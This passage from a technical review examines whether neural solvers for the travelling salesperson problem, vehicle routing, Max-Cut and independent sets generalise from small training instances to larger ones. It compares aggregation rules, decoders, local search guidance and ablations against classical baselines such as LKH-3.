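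Joshi and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning transfers better to new problem sizes than supervised learning. With greedy search it did so in all six cases, but with beam search the supervised networks had the smaller gap in four of the six. The advantage of reinforcement learning was largest between the most distant sizes and also held on problems of 150 to 500 cities, though no network came close to the best tours there. Switching to a different GNN encoder with less than half the weights made a negligible difference.

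### Training on small problems because large ones cost too much

In their 2020 study, Joshi and colleagues tested the stages of the pipeline one at a time. They trained most networks on a mixture of problems with 20 to 50 cities, then used them on larger problems without further training (zero-shot transfer). The test set had 1,280 problems at each size from 10 to 200 cities, in steps of ten. Each network had about 350,000 weights and trained on 12.8 million examples, counting repeats. The researchers limited the search to a beam of 128 tours because a wide search can hide a network's failure to generalise. The study later appeared in *Constraints* as *Learning the travelling salesperson problem requires rethinking generalization* (2022).

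The networks were trained on small problems because training on large ones took much longer. On one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, reinforcement learning took about 16 hours for a mixture of problems with 20 to 50 cities, 109 hours for 100 cities and 496 hours for 200 cities. Even after 496 hours, the network trained on 200 cities did worse on problems of that size than both furthest insertion and the network trained only on 20 to 50 cities.

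That comparison somewhat favours training on small problems. Training on TSP200 was unstable at the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, so the TSP200 network learned at a tenth of that rate. With more time, it might have overtaken the network trained on small problems. Further training on 1.28 million TSP200 problems improved the network that started on small ones, but it too did worse than furthest insertion. Joshi and colleagues stress that these results reflect their computing budget and could change with more computation.

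In a separate experiment they used supervised learning to train five networks on complete graphs. Four were each trained on a single size, 20, 50, 100 or 200 cities, and the fifth on a mixture of 20 to 50 cities. Only the network trained on 100 cities beat furthest insertion on 200-city problems. It generalised poorly to very small problems, and the network trained on 20 cities generalised poorly to large ones. The mixture kept the gap low from 20 to 50 cities, but on larger problems it was no better than training on 50 cities alone.

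Training on mixed sizes therefore helped with sizes between those used in training, but not with sizes beyond them. This agrees with what Yehudai and colleagues found on other tasks. Supervised training was also faster on the mixture, taking about 10 hours compared with 16 on TSP50.

### Which cities count as neighbours

The next experiment compared two ways of leaving out edges. One joins each city to a fixed number of nearest cities, such as 10, at every problem size. The other joins each city to a fixed share of the cities, such as the nearest 20%, which means 4 neighbours on TSP20, 10 on TSP50 and 40 on TSP200. The second rule keeps the graph's diameter about constant, so information needs about the same number of layers to cross the graph at every size.

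Both rules made training faster, but only the fixed share transferred better than complete graphs to large problems. This seems to contradict the experiments with student networks, which did best when the number of neighbours stayed constant as graphs grew.

Geometry probably explains the difference. For a city away from the edge of the square, the nearest 20% of cities lie within a distance of about 0.25 at every problem size. The nearest ten cities lie within the same distance on TSP50, but within about 0.13 on TSP200. With a fixed number of neighbours, the network therefore gets shorter edges on larger problems than it had in most of its training, and three layers reach only half as far across the square on TSP200 as on TSP50. With a fixed share, each city has more neighbours on a larger problem, but they fill the same area. The graphon guarantees describe this situation, and it suits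 a network that takes a mean over neighbours.

The experiment cannot separate these effects because the number of neighbours, the edge lengths and the network's reach all changed together. A cleaner test would fix the number of neighbours and rescale the map so that edges had the same typical length at every size.

### Sums and stored averages

All later experiments used the 20% rule, so the number of neighbours grew with the number of cities. Joshi and colleagues compared sum, mean and maximum aggregation in otherwise identical networks. The choice made no difference on problems of 20 to 50 cities. On larger problems, mean and maximum aggregation did best, and sum aggregation did worse than a network that used no edges.

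Sums are the most expressive of the three by the 1-WL comparison, but this helps little here because each city has its own coordinates, so the network can tell any two cities apart before the first layer. Sums still have their drawback, since a city on TSP200 adds up 40 messages, while no city in training added up more than 10. Joshi and colleagues also found that the lengths of the node vectors stayed most stable across problem sizes with the maximum, whereas they fluctuated or grew with sums.

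Batch normalisation has a similar problem. It subtracts an average from each coordinate and divides by the standard deviation. During training it takes both from the current group of examples and keeps a running record of them for use after training. If the recorded average is 5 and the standard deviation 2, but values on large problems average 12, the rescaled values average 3.5 instead of 0, and the next layer receives inputs unlike those in training.

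Networks that normalised with the average and standard deviation stored from training transferred worse than networks without normalisation. Recomputing these values from the test problems fixed much of this, as did layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector separately. But with recomputed values, a tour can depend on which other problems the solver processes at the same time.

These are the cleanest tests in the study, since each changed one component and left training, decoder and search alone. They show that shifted node statistics are a cause of failure on larger problems, but they don't rule out other causes. Joshi and colleagues call the maximum and the fresh averages "temporary hacks".

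The comparison of aggregation functions used only the 20% rule, so it did not test sums on graphs with a fixed number of neighbours. Sums might do much better there, because the total could not quadruple.

### The two decoders

Joshi and colleagues compared decoders by pairing each with the same three kinds of encoder: a GNN with maximum aggregation, a Transformer that attends to all cities, and a network that processes each city alone. The step-by-step decoder fitted the training problems better and transferred much better to larger ones, even with the encoder that processes each city alone. This is possible because the decoder itself compares all remaining cities at every step.

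With one-shot decoders the encoder mattered more, and the GNN transferred better than the other two. All the one-shot solvers still generalised poorly.

The likely reason is that a one-shot decoder cannot take account of choices already made. If a cluster of cities has two equally short routes through it, the decoder may give high probabilities to the edges of both. A search that mixes the two routes can skip cities and have to reach them later along very long edges. Larger problems have more clusters where this can happen. Joshi and colleagues had already observed in 2019 that their one-shot network proposed several edges for cities in dense clusters and relied on beam search to choose between them.

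The 2020 comparison isolates the effect of the decoder in models limited to 350,000 weights. The one-shot solver of 2019 had over 10 million weights and reached near-optimal tours at its training size. Joshi and colleagues believe that networks this large memorise the patterns of small problems, but they tested one-shot networks only up to about 1.5 million weights. The 2019 results show that having many weights is not enough to make a one-shot solver transfer to larger instances.

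The step-by-step decoder is slower because it chooses cities one after another. On 1,280 problems with 200 cities each, it took 55 seconds with greedy search and 372 seconds with beam search of width 128.

### Search depends on how the network learned

The 2020 study also found that the earlier conclusion in favour of reinforcement learning depended on the search method. With greedy search, networks trained by reinforcement learning did better than supervised ones, both at the training sizes and on larger problems, but the supervised networks did better with beam search or sampling.

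The difference lies in how confident the networks are. Reinforcement learning with a greedy comparison tour rewards good greedy choices, and the resulting network gives its top choice for the next city a very high probability at each step, even on problems larger than any in training. In supervised training, the network always continues from Concorde's partial tour instead of its own, and it ends up less confident.

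A confident network gains little from sampling. If it gives the most likely next city a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the greedy tour has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%, so more than a third of all samples are the same tour. With a probability of 0.9 at each step, the greedy tour has a probability of about 0.003%, and 128 samples are nearly all different. The shortest of them can be much better than the greedy tour if the network's alternatives are sensible. On the largest problems in 2019, the alternatives were not sensible because the probabilities were nearly uniform, and sampling did worse than greedy search.

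The gap at TSP200 therefore depends on both the network and the search method, and the ranking of training methods can reverse when the search method changes. This also affects the comparison with furthest insertion, which does no search.

### More data, more weights, more layers

Joshi and colleagues also doubled the number of weights, trained for about ten times as long on 20 to 50 cities, and measured the gap on TSP50 and TSP100 with greedy search. Larger networks learned better. The networks trained by reinforcement learning kept improving at both sizes, while the supervised ones eventually stopped improving.

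They attribute the difference to labels, because reinforcement learning used new random problems throughout, while the supervised networks reused the same 1.28 million solved problems. But new labels are quick to compute at these sizes. Concorde takes at most 10 milliseconds per problem, so it could solve 12.8 million, ten times as many, in under 36 hours on a single processor core. The plateau therefore results from the fixed training set and is not evidence that supervised learning must stall on small problems. For TSP100, 12.8 million labels would take about 37 days on one core, and for much larger problems labels are scarce. Greedy search also favoured reinforcement learning in this test.

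Joshi and colleagues trained recurrent encoders with three or six repetitions of their layer and tested them with up to nine. The recurrent encoders transferred better than ordinary ones when the number of repetitions was the same in training and testing, but using more repetitions on larger problems did not improve results. Wang and colleagues later found that extra repetitions also did not help networks trained only on final answers. Neither supervised labels nor tour lengths specify what a TSP encoder's intermediate states should be.

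### Other solvers of the same period

In *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (2017), furthest insertion also matched another learned solver, S2V-DQN, on random problems, and did slightly better in some cases. 2-opt, a classical method that improves a tour by exchanging two edges at a time, did the same.

S2V-DQN, however, transferred well. The survey *Learning Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs* (2020) reports that after training on 50 to 100 cities, its tours were 7.3% longer than the best known at that size and 10.7% longer at 1,000 to 1,200 cities. The network chooses only which city to add next, and a fixed, classical rule inserts it at the best place in the tour. That rule works at every size, which may explain much of the stability, but the trade-off was a larger gap at the training size than the 2019 solvers had.

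Results on real maps varied just as widely. *Learning to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems on Real-World Graphs in Linear Time* (2020) trained three solvers on random problems with 100 cities and tested them on eight standard problems with 226 to 417 cities. Furthest insertion has an average gap of 9.8% on these eight problems. The paper's own solver averaged 8.4%, S2V-DQN 9.4% and a graph pointer network 36%. On one map, the graph pointer network's tour was more than twice as long as the best. The other two solvers beat furthest insertion on problems up to about four times their training size, but only by a point or so, and a different set of eight maps could easily change the order.

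These solvers all applied their networks to larger instances than they were trained on. *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model to Arbitrarily Large TSP Instances* (Fu, Qiu and Zha, 2020) avoids this by using a small network to score the edges of many small pieces of a large problem. A separate search then combines the scores into a tour.

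## Whether later solvers transfer to larger problems

Solvers published since 2021 come within a few percent of the best known tours on problems with 1,000 or even 10,000 cities, often after training on 100 cities or fewer. Their designers used four approaches:

- cutting a large problem into pieces of the training size
- letting the decoder re-read the remaining cities after every choice
- using the network to guide a local search, which improves a complete tour by small changes
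- training the network further on problems of the target size, without known solutions.

Further training is the only approach that changes the network's weights. The others keep a network trained on small problems and change its input or how much the solver relies on it.

All of these solvers compete with LKH-3, a hand-designed program by Keld Helsgaun that improves a tour through chains of edge exchanges. It doesn't guarantee an optimal tour, but its tours are nearly optimal. Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, measured a gap of 0.14% on TSP1000 for LKH-3's fastest setting, which took about 0.2 seconds per problem on one processor core. Solving TSP10000 exactly is infeasible, so gaps at that size are measured against long LKH-3 runs.

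### Pieces of the training size

The 2020 method of Fu, Qiu and Zha trains a network on problems with 20 or 50 cities. For a large problem, it takes a city and its nearest neighbours, rescales this piece to fill the unit square, and uses the network to score every edge in it. It repeats this until the pieces cover the map, then averages the scores of edges that lie in several pieces. The table of scores, called a heatmap, guides a search for the tour.

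The rescaling deals with the edge lengths that caused problems for the 2019 solvers. On TSP10000, a city's 50 nearest neighbours lie within a distance of about 0.04, and when enlarged they look much like a TSP50 problem. *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports a gap of 3.2% on TSP1000 in 40 seconds per problem, and 4.4% on TSP10000 in 401 seconds. The gap hardly grows with size, but the search is probably much of the reason.

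GLOP, a 2024 solver, starts from a complete tour, cuts it into short stretches and has a network re-solve each stretch with its ends fixed. Davidovitch and colleagues measured gaps of 3.9% on TSP1000 and 5.3% on TSP10000, in about 0.3 and 1.8 seconds per problem. In *Empowering Targeted Neighborhood Search via Hyper Tour for Large-Scale TSP*, Lu, Ma and Tao (2026) object that such methods refine each piece separately. If a tour crosses between two halves of the map four times when two would be enough, no short stretch contains all four crossings, so re-solving stretches cannot remove the extra two.

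### Decoders that re-read the remaining problem

The step-by-step solver of 2018 computes the city vectors once, before it chooses the first city. LEHD and BQ-NCO, both from 2023, move most of the network into the decoder and recompute the vectors at every step. Once the tour has covered some cities, the remaining task is to find the shortest path from the latest city through all unvisited ones and back to the start. The positions of the other visited cities no longer matter, so the decoder leaves them out.

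Training on 100 cities therefore also gives practice on remaining problems of 99, 98 and so on. On TSP1000, the remaining problem is a familiar size only for the last tenth of the tour. The table gives Davidovitch and colleagues' results for both solvers, which were trained on 100 cities and then always took the most probable next city. The times are averages per problem.

| Solver | TSP500 | TSP1000 | Time | TSP10000 | Time |
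|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BQ-NCO | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.4 s | 24.0% | 35 s |
| LEHD | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.8 s | 27.3% | 630 s |

Both solvers transfer well to problems ten times the training size but fail at a hundred times. At 10,000 cities, their tours are about as long as those found by always travelling to the nearest unvisited city, a method that had a gap of 24.7% on TSP100.

Run time is a second obstacle. If the decoder compares every pair of the m remaining cities, the work is proportional to m² for one step and n³ for a whole tour of n cities. Ten times as many cities then need about a thousand times the work. LEHD's measured time per problem grew about 790-fold.

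LEHD can also use extra time to improve a finished tour by rebuilding a random stretch and keeping the better version. Zhang and Swoboda list a gap of 0.75% on TSP1000 for LEHD with this step, but it takes 256 seconds per problem.

The shape of the decoder matters as well as its size. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, trained twelve decoders with 1.3 to 144 million weights on 100-city problems. Doubling the number of weights by adding layers roughly halved the gap on TSP100, while doubling it by lengthening the vectors cut the gap by only 15 to 24%. A narrow network with 42 layers and 9 million weights beat a wide one with 12 layers and 41 million weights.

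### Networks that guide a local search

A local search starts from a complete tour and makes small changes, and a network can help choose which edges to remove. Hudson, Malencia and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Network Guided Local Search for the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, trained a GNN to predict each edge's regret, the percentage by which the best tour lengthens if it has to contain that edge. If the best tour has length 7.76 and the best tour containing the edge has length 7.92, the regret is about 2%. When the search gets stuck, it penalises edges with high predicted regret and tries to replace them. After training on 20-city problems, the solver had a gap of 2.6% on TSP100, against 18.8% for the best of the earlier learned solvers in the comparison.

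Other researchers trained networks to choose the changes themselves. Such a network repeatedly picks a 2-opt move, an exchange of two edges. Irazusta Garmendia (2026), in *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer*, tested three established networks of this kind, all trained on 100 cities. From 500 cities on, all three did worse than greedy 2-opt, which involves no learning. He suggests three causes:

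- The value of a move depends on which city follows which, and the networks receive this only through an encoding of each city's position in the tour. In one common encoding, a rule that looks one position ahead at 100 cities looks about ten positions ahead at 1,000.
- Edges in good tours are about three times shorter at 1,000 cities than at 100.
- The number of possible moves grows with n², while the gains of the best ones shrink. An estimate of the gain that is good enough for ranking 100-city moves may be too coarse for 1,000 cities.

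His own solver, NICO, represents the tour by its edges, describes them with numbers that don't depend on the scale of the map, and adds the exact gain of each move to the network's score for it. The network then only has to learn a correction to the greedy choice. After training on at most 100 cities, NICO had a gap of 1.1% on TSP1000, compared with 10.7% for greedy 2-opt and 36% for the best earlier network of this kind. The scale-independent features helped only when combined with the exact gains, because alone they lack the information needed to compute a gain.

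HyperNS, the solver of Lu and colleagues, reaches larger problems by combining pieces with local search. A network trained on 100 cities scores the edges of many small pieces. HyperNS keeps the best edges, uses them to group the cities, and solves a small problem with one point per group. The solution provides a starting tour and a list of suspicious long edges between groups. The search then removes the edges around one suspicious edge at a time and repairs the tour with a classical method. The gap was 0.3% on TSP1000, at about 25 seconds per problem, and 0.9% on TSP10000, at about 209 seconds. These gaps are small for a network trained on 100 cities, but the classical repair contributes much of the result.

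### ResizeCO: training further without solutions

ResizeCO, the solver of Davidovitch and colleagues, is based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to restore corrupted data. In training, they hide a random share of the edges in a near-optimal tour, and the network predicts the hidden edges from the visible ones. To solve a new problem, the network starts with every edge hidden and returns a heatmap.

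Earlier diffusion solvers of this type performed poorly on much larger problems. One of them, MaskCO, trained on 100-city problems, produced tours 8.1% longer than the reference on TSP1000 and 362% longer on TSP10000. ResizeCO makes three changes.

The first change is to the encoder. ResizeCO adds a small message-passing network to each layer of MaskCO's plain Transformer. This network averages over each city's nearest neighbours, with larger weights for closer ones, and its output determines the attention weights between cities. The number of neighbours is 20 or a tenth of all cities, whichever is larger. From 200 cities on, it is thus a fixed share of the cities, which is also the rule that transferred best in the experiments of Joshi and colleagues. After training on TSP100, both encoders attend mostly to nearby cities at that size, but only the one with message passing still does so on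 TSP1000.

Davidovitch and colleagues then train the network by reinforcement learning at the target size, where good solutions take a lot of computation to find. For each problem, the network builds a group of 8 to 64 tours, one city at a time from different starting cities. A short 2-opt pass repairs obvious mistakes, and the reward is the negative length of the repaired tour. As in the earlier solvers, training makes the choices behind shorter tours more likely, but it compares each tour with the group's average instead of with a greedy tour. In most runs, a penalty keeps the heatmap close to that of the original network. The 2-opt pass has to stop early because otherwise all tours in a group might end at the same local optimum, leaving no differences in length to learn from.

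How a solver builds the tour also matters. Most heatmap solvers add the highest-scoring edges anywhere on the map until they have a tour. Reinforcement learning with this method did not improve the network, even when Davidovitch and colleagues computed the probabilities exactly. They attribute this to the method comparing unrelated edges from different parts of the map, whereas the city-by-city method compares only edges that leave the same city.

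The last change is a stronger final search, which runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and exchanges up to five edges at a time. LKH-3 follows one chain of exchanges as far as it will go before trying another, whereas ResizeCO extends thousands of chains at once, keeps the most promising at each step, and applies all improvements that do not overlap.

The ablations remove one component at a time. The table gives the gap in percent, with the size of the original training problems followed by the size of the test problems:

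| Version | 100 to 500 | 500 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| No reinforcement learning at the target size | 2.71 | 0.77 | 3.23 |
| No earlier training on small problems | 2.29 | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| Plain Transformer encoder | 0.52 | 0.27 | 2.42 |
| No GPU search | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1.29 |

Most of the success in both columns that start from 100 cities comes from further training. Training on small problems still helps, because a network trained only at the target size ends with a gap of 2.3 to 2.8%. The local encoder makes little difference when the size grows two- or fivefold, but a large difference when it grows tenfold. ResizeCO therefore shows that small problems give a good starting point, but it provides much less evidence about zero-shot transfer. It normally needs a separate training run for each of its three target sizes. A single run on a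 mixture of sizes gave slightly larger gaps of 0.36% on TSP500, 0.97% on TSP1000 and 4.27% on TSP10000.

The comparison with LKH-3 depends on problem size and the time available. The times below are totals for 128 problems of 1,000 cities and 16 problems of 10,000 cities.

| Solver | TSP1000 gap | Time | TSP10000 gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResizeCO, first trained on 100 cities | 0.81% | 7.5 s | 4.03% | 43 s |
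| ResizeCO, first trained on 500 or 1,000 cities | 0.21% | 5.9 s | 2.05% | 34 s |
| The same, best of 32 tours | 0.10% | 1 min | 1.83% | 8.8 min |
| LKH-3, fastest setting | 0.14% | 23 s | 0.09% | 5.6 min |
| LKH-3, 32 trials | 0.04% | 56 s | −0.02% | 7.7 min |

In the second and third rows, the original training size was 500 cities for TSP1000 and 1,000 cities for TSP10000.

ResizeCO is the better choice if a user needs an answer almost at once. With a minute for TSP1000 or six minutes for TSP10000, LKH-3 finds better tours. ResizeCO was also timed on a GPU, whereas LKH-3 was timed on a single processor core. Because the 128 problems are independent, eight cores could run the fastest LKH-3 setting on them in about three seconds.

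ResizeCO does better against classical methods on vehicle routing, where each customer has a demand and each vehicle a limited capacity. After training on problems with 1,000 customers and then 10,000, it solved 128 problems with 10,000 customers in 50 minutes, and its routes were 0.1% shorter than the reference routes. Routes from HGS, a leading classical solver, were 0.8% longer than the reference after 2.2 hours. The reference routes come from four-hour HGS runs, so they aren't optimal.

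On real maps of about 12,000 to 14,000 cities, ResizeCO's gap rose to 5.4%. Davidovitch and colleagues trained only on random cities, so these maps differ from the training data in geometry as well as size.

### Does the network help, or only the search?

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, raised a general objection to heatmap solvers. They examined the search that Fu, Qiu and Zha introduced and several later solvers adopted. The search starts from a random tour and repeatedly exchanges edges. It favours new edges with high scores, and edges it has rarely tried get a bonus. When an exchange shortens the tour, the search raises the weights of the edges it added.

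The search itself identifies which edges are good for the problem at hand, so the initial scores may matter less the longer it runs. The networks train on a substitute objective, such as imitating a known tour, without running the search, so a network with a lower training loss does not necessarily lead the search to a shorter tour.

To test this, Xia and colleagues replaced the network with a formula called SoftDist:

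score of edge (i, j) = e^(−d(i, j)/τ) / sum over all other cities k of e^(−d(i, k)/τ)

Here d is the distance, and the parameter τ sets how strongly the scores favour the nearest city. For τ = 0.0051 and a city with neighbours at distances 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, the scores are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.002. Xia and colleagues chose τ by running the complete search with many values, so they tuned it on the real objective. The best values were 0.0066 for TSP500, 0.0051 for TSP1000 and 0.0018 for TSP10000. These shrink roughly in proportion to the spacing between cities, 1/√n. Adjusting τ therefore corrects for the change in edge lengths that the 2019 networks could not handle.

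Zhang and Swoboda collected results for several sets of scores, all followed by this type of search. Two of the sets come from Pan and colleagues (2026) and use no learning. One gives every edge a score of zero, and the other is called GT-Prior. The table gives gaps in percent and the time per problem at the largest size.

| Scores | Learned | TSP500 | TSP1000 | TSP10000 | Time, TSP10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
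| Fu, Qiu and Zha | yes | 2.54 | 3.22 | 4.39 | 401 s |
| DIMES | yes | 1.76 | 2.46 | 3.19 | 1,219 s |
| DIFUSCO | yes | 0.46 | 1.17 | 2.58 | 1,076 s |
| SoftDist | one parameter | 1.44 | 2.20 | 3.13 | 1,012 s |
| All zero | no | 0.66 | 1.16 | 3.79 | 102 s |
| GT-Prior | no | 0.50 | 0.85 | 2.13 | 101 s |

SoftDist beats two of the three networks. The row of zeros is stronger evidence against the networks, because on TSP1000 a search with no information about the edges does as well as one with DIFUSCO's scores. DIFUSCO is a diffusion model that needs solved problems of every size to train on, so it should have an advantage. The zeros also beat SoftDist at the two smaller sizes, probably because the search settings differed. Xia and colleagues kept the same default settings at every size.

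Min (2024), in *Comment on paper*, replied that the experiments contradict the claim that a distance formula is always enough. Even after the search for the best τ, SoftDist did worse on TSP1000 than a network trained without solutions. The published figures support this. Min's own solver, UTSP, has a gap of 1.18% in 41 seconds, and SoftDist has 2.20% in 101 seconds. But the all-zero scores reach 1.16% in 100 seconds, so UTSP's remaining advantage is its shorter run time. Its designers had also adjusted the search settings to each problem size.

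Xia and colleagues also compared heatmap solvers with LKH-3 on the same hardware and with the same running time. They divided LKH-3's gap by the other solver's gap, so a solver with a gap of 1% scores 10% if LKH-3's gap is 0.1%. They found that heatmap solvers did much worse than LKH-3 whatever the running time or search settings.

### What an ablation has to show

To show that learning helps, a test has to keep the search and its running time fixed and change only the edge scores. It should compare the network's scores with those from a distance formula and with equal scores for all edges, tuning the search settings equally carefully for each. Evidence of transfer to larger problems also requires the network's lead to persist at sizes above those it was trained on.

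Greedy 2-opt is close to a control for NICO's network, because without the network NICO's decoder would also rank 2-opt moves by gain. Greedy 2-opt has a gap of 10.7%, compared with 1.1% for NICO. But it stops as soon as no single move helps, while NICO continues for a fixed number of steps. A fairer control would give a classical search the same number of steps and a way to escape local optima.

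HyperNS gives less evidence that its network helps. Replacing the network with an earlier version changed the average gap by 0.10 percentage points. The search had a larger effect: using the one that Xia and colleagues criticised raised the gap on TSP10000 from 0.93% to 3.99%. None of the ablations replaced the network's scores with distances.

ResizeCO passes part of the test. With the same GPU search, the gap on TSP1000 was 3.23% for the network without further training and 0.81% for the complete one, so the network still affects the result after the search. But every version in the ablations includes a network. Running the GPU search on tours from SoftDist or furthest insertion would show how much a network adds.

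Good results with little search are also evidence that a network is useful. Zhang and Swoboda's solver, TRM4CO, applies one small network repeatedly, builds a tour from its scores and finishes with one 2-opt pass. It had gaps of 0.11% on TSP500 and 0.27% on TSP1000, in 2.1 and 4.4 seconds per problem. When they trained it from scratch on its own solutions, with the same 2-opt pass, the gap on TSP500 was 2.26%, so the quality of the scores clearly matters when the search is this weak. They trained TRM4CO on solved problems at each test size, so these results are not evidence of transfer.

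### Max-Cut: a valid bound at every size

The gap for the Max-Cut network in the first section grew from 0.6% at 100 nodes to 4.1% at 200. Both figures are for an upper bound on the cut (the number of edges between the two groups of nodes), not the cut itself.

The bound is used in an exact method called branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases by fixing which group some nodes belong to. It discards a case once an upper bound shows that the case cannot beat the best cut so far. The usual bound comes from a relaxation, an easier problem in which each node gets a direction in space instead of one of two groups. Solving this relaxation for every case takes most of the time, so *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* uses a network to predict the solution, then shifts the prediction until it gives a valid upper bound. Poor transfer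 therefore slows the method but does not make its answer wrong, a guarantee that the routing solvers lack.

The slowdown could be severe, because the method can discard a case only if its bound is less than one edge above the best cut. A test graph with 100 nodes has about 495 edges, so an error of 0.6% is at most three edges. A graph with 200 nodes has about 1,990 edges, and its largest cut contains at least half of them, so an error of 4.1% is at least 40 edges.

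On another family of graphs, with 100 nodes and half of all possible edges, the method ran 9.1 times as fast with the network as with a conventional solver for the relaxation, although it examined 17% more cases. BiqCrunch, a classical exact solver with tighter bounds, was still about 17 times faster than the version with the network. On 180-node graphs of the same family, the network failed with layer normalisation but gave reasonably small gaps with a different normalisation or none. Layer normalisation therefore does not always help on larger problems, although it did for the TSP networks of Joshi and colleagues.

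### Independent sets: networks against greedy and random methods

An independent set is a set of nodes with no edge between any two of them, and the task is to find the largest one. A simple greedy method adds a node with the fewest neighbours to the set, deletes it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until no nodes are left. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2023) argued that modern GNNs do worse than classical greedy algorithms on problems like this one. Böther and colleagues (2022) found that they could replace the network in a well-known tree search with random numbers, because classical steps that simplify the graph produced its good results.

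Zhang and Swoboda give more recent figures on this dispute, for random graphs of 700 to 800 nodes, where each possible edge is present with probability 0.15, and for graphs of up to 1,347 nodes derived from logic formulas. KaMIS is a hand-designed solver. RLSA and iSCO are samplers that use no learning; they change a set at random and favour larger sets. The table gives the average size of the set found and the time per graph.

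| Method | Learned | Random graphs | Time | Logic graphs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KaMIS | no | 44.87 | 24 s | 425.96 | 4.5 s |
| DIFUSCO | yes | 41.12 | 7.4 s | 425.13 | 1.6 s |
| COExpander | yes | 42.56 | 1.2 s | 425.28 | 1.3 s |
| COExpander, then RLSA | partly | 45.27 | 4.5 s | 425.45 | 8.6 s |
| RLSA | no | 45.05 | 0.65 s | – | – |
| iSCO | no | 45.15 | 55 s | 424.16 | 87 s |
| TRM4CO | yes | 45.04 | 373 s | 425.96 | 2.2 s |

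The critics are right about the diffusion solvers of 2023 to 2025 on the random graphs. TRM4CO has since overtaken KaMIS, but it takes over 500 times as long as RLSA to find sets of the same size. A network followed by a sampler gives the best result, 45.27 against 45.05 for RLSA alone. However, it ran for 4.5 seconds, seven times as long as RLSA, so a fair test would give RLSA the same time.

On the logic graphs the order reverses: every network in the table beats iSCO in a small fraction of its time, and TRM4CO matches KaMIS. These graphs share structure that a network can learn. The networks trained on graphs of the same kind and size as the test graphs, so the results suggest that learning helps but don't show whether it would still help on larger graphs.
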